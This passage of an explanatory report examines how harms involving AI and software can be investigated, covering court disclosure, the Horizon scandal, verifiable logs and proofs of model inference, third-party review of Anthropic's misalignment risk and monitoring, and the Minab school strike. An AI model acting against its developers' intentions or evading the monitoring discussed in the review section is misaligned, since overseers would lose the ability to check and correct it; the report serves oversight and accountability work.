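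Disclosure is also slow. The company had 21 days to comply with the March order, and the judge then gave it another 30 days to find tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). In August 2026, almost three years after the plaintiffs sued, the two sides were still arguing about which defences the company could raise (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

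### The EU's new presumptions

A company may calculate that withholding a record will hurt it less than producing it. American judges can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets a lower bar. It treats software as a product, so its manufacturer is liable for harm that a defect causes, even if nobody was careless. A claim can proceed in four steps:

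1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

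Suppose a patient dies of an overdose after an AI-controlled pump sets the dose, and the manufacturer refuses to produce the pump's log. The court would presume that the pump was defective. It would probably also presume that the defect caused the death, because an overdose is the typical result of a faulty dosing system. The manufacturer could rebut both presumptions, but the log would probably be its best evidence.

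A court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the claimant has received the evidence. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. This could help a family that has a model's weights but cannot work out why the model output a particular dose.

Even with the presumptions, the patient's family would have to make it plausible that the software, not a nurse, had set the dose. The disclosure duty also applies only to the defendant, so if the family sues the manufacturer and the hospital holds the log, they will need some other rule to get it. The duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could argue it had nothing to disclose.

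The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, but not a refused loan or a discriminatory hiring decision. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure in more kinds of cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so older systems stay under the old law. Each country must also pass its own legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, in late summer 2026, three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament,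 according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured Austrian may have to wait for the national law.

### Horizon and the reliable computer

English courts have long presumed the opposite, that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working. Parliament repealed that requirement just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Over the next 15 years the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches, mostly because Horizon showed money missing.

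To challenge the presumption, these sub-postmasters needed evidence of faults in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. When 555 of them sued as a group, they asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers recorded faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted, arguing at different times that the log might not exist, that it was irrelevant and that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually obtained thousands of entries.

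In 2015, the screen at one branch froze while a sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000. She kept pressing Enter, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and her accounts appeared to be £24,000 short. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that the original version was "not remotely robust".

The error records showed that Horizon could be wrong, but they did not explain every missing sum. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon and the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the faults, which made the trials unfair. The court did not find that a bug had caused each shortfall. It upheld three other convictions because they had not depended on Horizon in the same way. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

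In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. That presumption is even harder to defend for AI, because an AI system can produce a wrong output while every part of the computer works as designed.

### State secrets

The US government can keep classified evidence out of a lawsuit through the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The judge may read the document in private first, but often does not. If the claim succeeds, the court removes the evidence without assuming that it would have helped the person suing, and sometimes the whole case ends. The effect of secrecy is therefore almost the opposite of its effect under the EU directive.

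These rules come from the Supreme Court's 1953 decision in *United States v. Reynolds*. A bomber testing secret equipment had crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the court upheld its refusal without reading the report. When the Air Force declassified it decades later, the report described poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the equipment. A later court found that the government had not lied, since details of the flight might have been sensitive. A judge who had read the report in 1953 could at least have considered releasing the pages on maintenance.

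Al-Rawi's family would probably not get as far as an argument about state secrets, because the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes harm in foreign countries and harm from combat.

### The civilian casualty files

A person who can't sue over a death may still be able to sue for documents. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that withholds records has to justify its decision to a judge, who can examine the records privately and order the release of any parts that aren't exempt. Properly classified information is exempt, and judges usually defer to the agency on what qualifies.

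*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) shows how much records requests and a lawsuit can yield. The New York Times began filing requests in March 2017 and then sued. By the end of 2021 it had obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible and recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of those (about 25 at most). The military had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

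Some files included messages that controllers and aircrew typed during an attack. In a file from Mosul in January 2017, somebody typed "looks like children as well" near the end of a series of strikes that killed eight civilians. The military had blacked out the crew's earlier count of people in the building. Messages like these are more useful than a later report for establishing an AI system's role, because a controller might mention in passing where a target came from.

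This collection is a limited test of Airwars' finding that US civilian harm assessments don't examine targeting technology. The strikes took place between September 2014 and January 2018, and Maven reached Iraq and Syria only in December 2017, so nearly all of the files would contain nothing about Maven even if the investigators had looked for it. Files on later strikes would be a better test.

Anyone requesting those files should ask for particular records, such as the messages and the list of intelligence products in the target folder, because the Act doesn't require an agency to answer questions or create records. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. In 2013 an appeals court rejected such a refusal by the CIA because President Obama and other officials had already spoken publicly about drone strikes. Moore's statement about the February 2024 strikes might help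 a requester in the same way, but it didn't mention al-Qaim, and Maven's own records have long been exempt from the Act.

### The Kabul investigation

Inspectors general can read files that a journalist can't get. After the strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon assigned the investigation to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The Pentagon published only one page of his report, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*. That page attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and reports no violation of the law. The full report is classified and went to commanders.

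Maven played no part in this strike, but the page shows how little a summary could reveal about a strike that did involve an AI system. "Confirmation bias" could describe an analyst who misread a video, or one who trusted a label that software put on the screen. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* notes that Said did not share the specific intelligence that made the driver a target. Without that intelligence, readers can't tell what role any source of information played.

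Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* argues that the military could have released much more about the strike. In 2016 the military published a redacted report of about 120 pages on its attack on a hospital in Kunduz, along with hundreds of pages of supporting documents. The writer had advised Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, but the comparison is fair. The article also questions whether Sami Said, an Air Force general, was independent enough to investigate a drone strike. Said revealed that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but only in answer to a question.

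The New York Times later used freedom of information suits to obtain footage of the strike and 66 partly redacted pages from a separate Central Command investigation. So some of the evidence could be released without publishing Said's report.

The Pentagon also has a civilian inspector general, who is more independent of the armed services and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. That office has examined Maven, but its 2022 report was about how the military managed the programme's contracts. The defence secretary can halt its investigations on national security grounds but must tell Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Donald Trump did in January 2025, when he removed more than a dozen other inspectors general as well.

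### Committees and regulators

Legislative committees can read classified files too, and can publish some of what they find. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records on the torture of prisoners. In 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages that described what happened to named individuals. The full report, more than ten times as long, stayed classified, and courts later held that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover it because it belonged to Congress.

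A committee could do something similar for Maven by asking the military which strikes the software had supported and publishing a list of those that killed civilians. This would show that the software was used in those strikes without revealing how it works. But the committee would need a majority that wanted to know, and an executive branch willing to hand over the files without a prolonged dispute.

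Regulators can demand records from companies before anyone sues. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

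A subpoena isn't evidence that a company did anything wrong, and the FTC generally has to keep what it receives confidential. The public usually learns the details only if the agency brings a case. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly matched thousands of customers to suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. If that account is right, it supports all four claims about the system, including that it contributed to the harm, because the staff had no other reason to stop her. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

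Victims can sometimes benefit from a regulator's work even if the regulator publishes nothing. In the nH Predict case, the judge ordered the insurer to produce its records of government investigations into its use of AI for this type of care, though she refused to give the plaintiffs everything the insurer had ever sent to a government body.

### What insiders can show

Insiders can describe things an organisation may not have written down, such as spoken instructions, ignored warnings and common shortcuts. Officers described spending 20 seconds on a Lavender target, for example. None of the 1,311 casualty files included a finding of wrongdoing, but people who had worked with Talon Anvil, a secret American unit that directed many of the strikes in Syria, told The New York Times that it often sidestepped rules meant to protect civilians.

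An insider can also expose a false official answer. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified in the Horizon case that staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. A Fujitsu manager disputed this in a witness statement but later had to correct the statement. Roll had left the company about 15 years earlier and could not identify which accounts anyone had altered. But he knew that it was possible, so the claimants' lawyers knew what to ask about.

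Most insiders know only part of what happened. The engineer who trained a targeting model may know that it confuses tractors with rocket launchers but not where the army used it. An officer may remember that a target came from the software but not which version was running. If their accounts are independent, together they can support a finding that neither could support alone.

Anonymity makes insiders' accounts harder to assess. A reporter can check an anonymous source's identity and job, but readers can't, and a court can't cross-examine someone it can't identify. The details that would let others check the story, such as a date or the name of a target, are often the ones that would reveal the source. A claim such as "the software picked the house" is easier to test if the insider can name a document, because a judge or a committee can demand a target folder by its number.

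### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law protects insiders mainly when they go to officials. US law forbids retaliation against service members who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the report. After a 2019 airstrike killed dozens of people near Baghuz in Syria, an Air Force lawyer, Dean Korsak, reported a possible war crime to his superiors and then to the Pentagon's inspector general. When he saw no result, he wrote to a Senate committee. Gene Tate, who worked on the case in the inspector general's office, said he lost his job after complaining about the lack of progress. The public learned of the strike from The New York Times in 2021.

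Giving classified documents to a newspaper is much riskier. The Espionage Act, under which the government prosecutes most leakers, doesn't let defendants argue that the leak served the public interest. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone strikes. One of the documents, which The Intercept published in 2015, showed that nearly nine in ten people killed in airstrikes during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets, a figure no official channel had made public.

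Employees of AI companies don't face the Espionage Act unless they work with classified material, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements. A 2016 federal law gives them immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation, but not if they tell a journalist.

California's SB 53 protects staff at the largest AI developers when they report a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who learned that a chatbot had given one patient fatal advice would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would protect employees across the industry who report AI security flaws, AI violations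 or dangers to the public.

The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go to the press if they first reported to the authorities and nobody acted in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But it leaves the rules on classified information to each country, and the AI Act excludes military systems. So a hospital technician who reported a faulty diagnostic system would have much better protection than an analyst who reported the same fault in targeting software.

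## Can a secret record be checked without being published?

Outsiders can test some claims about a record while it stays secret. This helps when the owner has good reasons to resist leaks and court orders, as an army does if its strike files name its informants. The methods range from filing a short string of characters with a court to letting a team of reviewers read everything and publish only their conclusions.

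### Lodging a hash

The simplest method uses a hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. A standard function called SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

Suppose an army creates this strike file:

1. 21:14. An analyst lists a parked car as a possible target.
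2. 21:31. The software labels the car "weapons transport", confidence 0.62.
3. 21:40. An officer approves the strike.
4. 22:05. An aircraft hits the car.

At 22:10 the army computes the file's hash, which begins 7f3a, and sends it to a court abroad. The court learns nothing about the strike from the hash, but it now holds a dated commitment to the file's contents. Sometime in the next two years, someone changes 0.62 in the file to 0.92. An inspector with a security clearance then hashes the file and gets a string beginning c05e, so the inspector knows that this is not the file the army hashed that night.

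The hash can't restore the original number or show which line changed. If the army had lodged a hash for each line, the inspector would find that only line 2 failed to match. But short lines are easy to guess. A confidence score between 0.00 and 1.00 has only 101 possible values, so an enemy who knew the rest of line 2 could hash every version and see which matched. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each line before hashing it.

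With a tree of hashes, the army can lodge one hash for the whole file instead of one for every line. It hashes the four salted lines to get *h*₁ to *h*₄. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *a*, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *b*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together and lodges only the result, the root. To prove what line 2 said, the army reveals that line, its salt, *h*₁ and *b*. The inspector computes *h*₂, then *a*, then the root, and compares it with the lodged one. Proving one line in a file of a million would require revealing only 20 hashes along with the line and its salt. The army could therefore show a family's lawyer the line about the software without showing the line about an informant.

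### Append-only logs

A log keeps growing, so its operator can chain the entries by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. Changing entry 40 then changes the hash of every entry after it. The operator lodges the latest hash at regular intervals, and a longer interval leaves more time to alter entries undetected. If the army lodged a hash only at midnight, it would have more than two hours to rewrite the 21:31 entry.

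*NovaFabric* (2026) traces this kind of chaining to the computer scientists Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. Their company later printed a hash every week in the classified section of The New York Times, where nobody could change it unnoticed. The largest current use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can check that a newer version of a log still contains every older entry. These checks need little data; *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

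An outside party must hold the hashes, because an army that keeps both the log and its hashes can change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that an append-only log of a company's AI agents still requires people to trust the company if the log is kept inside the company's own systems. An operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each inspector, so inspectors should compare the hashes they receive.

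### Attestation by the chip

A lodged hash does not establish which software wrote the record. Some processors can provide evidence of that through attestation, which works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the system starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. Designers can include the model's weights and settings.
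3. An inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attestation of the model's version as an open problem for investigators with black-box access. Hardware could help, but only if the chip signs a statement when each important decision is made and the operator keeps the statement.

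Researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells this kind of computing, found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. Trust is a bigger problem than the slowdown. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to physical snooping.

The hardware's resistance to tampering is doubtful when the suspect owns the computer. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted signing keys from fully updated machines and could use the keys to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server. An outside hacker rarely has that access, but an army or insurer always has it to its own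 servers. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks.

### Proving that a model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, much like a hash of them. It can later prove that this model produces a particular output from a particular input, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

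This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose an operator states that tables *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiply to give *C*. Repeating the calculation takes about a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about three million. If the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number *p*, as a clock's does at 12, a wrong *C* has at most a 1 in *p* chance of passing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion. Real systems use more elaborate tests that work on commitments to the tables, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the numbers so that the proof doesn't reveal them.

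Until recently these proofs were practical only for small models. In 2025 zkGPT took about 22 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. The table compares FlashProve with Solberg's Sable and with zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used as a baseline. The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the times are only roughly comparable.

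| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

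Proving a model's output with FlashProve takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model. That is too much for every chatbot reply but practical for life-and-death decisions. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so one for each of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran would cost less than $900 in total. But Sable would not suit a classified model, because about 20,000 of its proofs, taken together, would leak the model's weights.

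By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. That is enough for a recommendation such as "refuse" but not for a long intelligence summary, although an optional setting checks every token by a looser test. Both systems' proofs apply to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's version matched the original model's next token only 86.3% of the time. An insurer would have to give its staff the whole-number version, or it might be unable to prove the output they saw.

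Song's system avoids this by checking random samples of the calculation the company actually ran. But at the system's default settings, a company could skip just under half of that calculation and still pass. The system also took 450 seconds to prove one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Proofs could be most useful for replay. An insurer could prove that its committed model recommended refusing a patient's treatment, and that the same model would have recommended approval with one wrong diagnosis code corrected. This would show, without revealing the model, that the wrong code changed the recommendation. Nobody seems to have done this in a real dispute.

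### Missing entries, false inputs and other systems

These tools can show that a record is unaltered or that a given model ran, but none of them can show that the record is complete, that its inputs were true, or that nobody used another system.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because it can protect only the events that reach the recorder. If the operator numbers the entries, an inspector can spot a deleted entry but not an event that was never logged. Inspectors can sometimes find such gaps by comparing the log with an outside count. Central Command announced that it had struck more than 85 targets on the night of the al-Qaim strike, so a log listing only 80 targets for that night would be incomplete. Bomb inventory records could provide a similar check. But there is no outside count of how often an officer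 looked at the software's suggestions.

The tools also do not test whether the input was true. If a target list still describes a clinic as a barracks, a proof that the model processed the entry correctly would only help the operator argue that the software made no error.

The hardest possibility to exclude is that someone used another AI system. An analyst could paste a list of phone numbers into a chatbot on a different computer, and the official system's log would still pass every test. Ruling this out would require control over every computer the analyst had access to.

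A zero-knowledge proof alone does not even establish that the AI system was used. As Song explains, it shows that the operator holds a valid trace of the computation, but not which machine ran it. An army could produce the trace a year after the strike. An investigator would also need a hash of the output, deposited before the officer gave the order, and some record that the officer saw the output.

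### Warheads behind an information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. A full measurement of its radiation would reveal part of its secret design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

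Several prototypes have worked. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one on a real weapon component for a Russian delegation. It tested six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. Russian scientists demonstrated their own device in 2009, using unclassified plutonium. Britain and Norway jointly built another, partly to show that a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament.

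The owner has to trust that the device won't leak secrets, and the inspector has to trust that no one has rigged its result. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around the 1970s processor from the Apple II, because it is harder to hide anything in a chip that simple.

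In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. The inspector fires neutrons through a reference warhead and through the object under test, and a detector behind each counts those that pass through. If the reference lets 600 neutrons through at one spot, the owner secretly loads both detectors with a count of 400 beforehand, so a genuine match gives 1,000 in each. The inspector sees only this agreed total. A fake that lets 700 through gives 1,100. If the owner loads one detector with 300 to hide this, the inspector, who chooses at random which detector goes behind which object, catches the trick half the time. After ten rounds, the owner would have about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping detection. A team led from Princeton tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, without any nuclear material.

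Governments have not adopted these devices for treaty inspections. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on inspections with information barriers from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into practice. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors use radiation detectors only to confirm declarations that an object was non-nuclear. Governments also had to agree to let inspectors near their warheads, and the prototypes suggest that technology was not the main obstacle.

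An information barrier for a strike file could be an agreed program on a sealed computer. It would search the army's records and reveal only one fact, such as whether the software output the target's coordinates before the officer approved the strike. The result would be weaker evidence than a warhead measurement, because a strike file contains only what the army's people and systems put there, while the radiation from plutonium doesn't depend on what its owner says. The barrier would be most useful if the army had lodged a hash of the file on the night of the strike.

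### Reviewers who read everything

A person with access to the secret files can ask follow-up questions, which a yes-or-no program can't. An inspector with security clearance who notices a gap in the log can ask who was on duty, then ask that officer what other software was open. Judges who read classified documents in private do a limited version of this. The public learns the conclusion but has to trust whoever reached it.

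A recent review of Anthropic shows how much withheld evidence can matter, although it concerns future risks rather than a past harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other things, whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The company published a redacted version and gave a fuller one to METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might also have agreed that the risk was low, but trusted the monitoring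 too much.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review and did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, looked more broadly at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment therefore includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although they still can't weigh the evidence.

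One difference between the two versions is now public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also estimated slightly less than two, but added that it was plausible the company had exceeded two. The public version gave the company's best estimate but omitted an important doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

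### The risk of capture

A reviewer who depends on an organisation for access may become reluctant to criticise it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

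Anthropic has since widened that access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, in October 2026 it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. This answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still redact evidence, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

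METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it hasn't been captured. The evidence would be stronger if one of METR's conclusions had made the company lose a product or a contract. Legal powers don't remove the risk of capture either. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied it, and the courts dismissed her suit without deciding whether she was right.

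Readers can allow for possible capture when they decide how much to believe a favourable report. Suppose two reviewers, one independent and one captured, each report "no AI contribution" in 95% of the cases where there was none. When there was one, the independent reviewer misses it 10% of the time, and the captured reviewer misses it or plays it down 60% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds would then think it about 90% likely that the AI system did not contribute if the favourable report came from the independent reviewer, but only 61% likely if it came from the captured one. Criticism from a captured reviewer is easier to believe, because a reviewer who is close to a company has little reason to invent faults in it.

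For a strike that killed civilians, a panel would be safer than a single reviewer, especially if the victims' lawyers could choose one of its cleared members. A law could guarantee the panel's access and give its members fixed terms. The panel could also publish the root hash of the file it read. If the government declassified the file 30 years later, anyone could check whether it was the file the panel had read and judge whether the panel had described it fairly.

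## How far did these methods get with the school strike in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters, human rights groups, military investigators, members of Congress and a UN mission have since investigated the strike, so it is a good test of what outsiders can learn by combining several methods. They identified the attacker within weeks, but almost everything they know about the software comes from unnamed officials.

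### Video, missile remains and a wall

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Video of the attack and remains of the missiles pointed to Tomahawks, which are American cruise missiles. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) points out that Iran has no known Tomahawks. Israel has no known Tomahawks either, so the United States was the only suspect left. The chemical weapons investigators used the same process of elimination in Syria.

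According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had once been inside the perimeter of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone who looked it up before the war could have learned that it was a school.

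The school was less than 100 yards from the base, so a missile aimed at the base might have gone astray. This matters for the question of AI because a stray missile's point of impact would not show how anyone chose the target. The UN mission rejected this explanation and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. It counted two missiles, which supports that conclusion. If one Tomahawk in 50 strayed that far, two would do so independently only once in 2,500 attacks. It is much more likely that somebody had entered the building's coordinates.

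The number of dead is less certain, but the uncertainty doesn't affect any claim about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the strike had killed at least 175 people. The UN mission later counted 157, including 123 children.

### The outdated target record

Open sources showed that the building was a school, but not why US forces had treated it as a military site. The first explanation came from officials in March. According to Futurism, they told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

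The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later Los Angeles Times report on how the data had stayed out of date. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years late.

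The Decoder, citing The New York Times, adds that the military had used seven-year-old images of the site. That would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the date Amnesty's analysis gives for the wall. If both dates are right, even these outdated images should have shown a building separate from the base, and the main problem was that nobody acted on what they showed.

An optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

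### Two accounts of the software's role

None of this establishes what Maven did. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 18 March, cleared it. The article drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who said that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff choose in advance. They said the compound had probably come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. By this account, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, so the mistake belonged to the people who had built and checked the list.

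Much of this account describes how the military normally works, and Albergotti often writes what "would have" happened. The account is useful evidence about the database but weaker evidence about what officers had on their screens in late February. The article also says the Maven Smart System can suggest targets and help rank priorities. A site can therefore be on a list for decades before software recommends hitting it on a particular day.

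EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation that Bloomberg had published by October, citing people involved in the military's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The software had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

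These sources were better placed to know than Semafor's, because people working on the review could have seen the files or heard from the officers involved. But they were passing on the review's findings, and readers can't check whether they saw the evidence themselves or heard a colleague's summary. They may also have had reasons to emphasize over-trust in the software rather than other failures.

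The Decoder mentions that Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the database, so Bloomberg may also have contributed to the reporting on the 2019 note. The two reports could therefore share sources.

The accounts agree more than the Semafor headline suggests. In both, people left the school listed in a database as a military site. The accounts differ on whether software then affected what happened to that entry.

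### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The military began its own investigation in March and soon reached a preliminary conclusion that American forces were probably responsible. The investigation apparently covers the technology, unlike the civilian harm assessments that Airwars has read. The New York Times reported that investigators were asking whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were to blame, and Democracy Now! reported at the end of March that they were examining Maven's role. If these reports are right, the investigation's file should contain evidence that no other known US investigation of civilian deaths has collected.

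The Pentagon has not released that evidence. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because the investigation was still open. More than 120 House Democrats asked the same question in a letter on 12 March, a few days after 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar one. Later that month, Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief had urged Washington to finish its inquiry.

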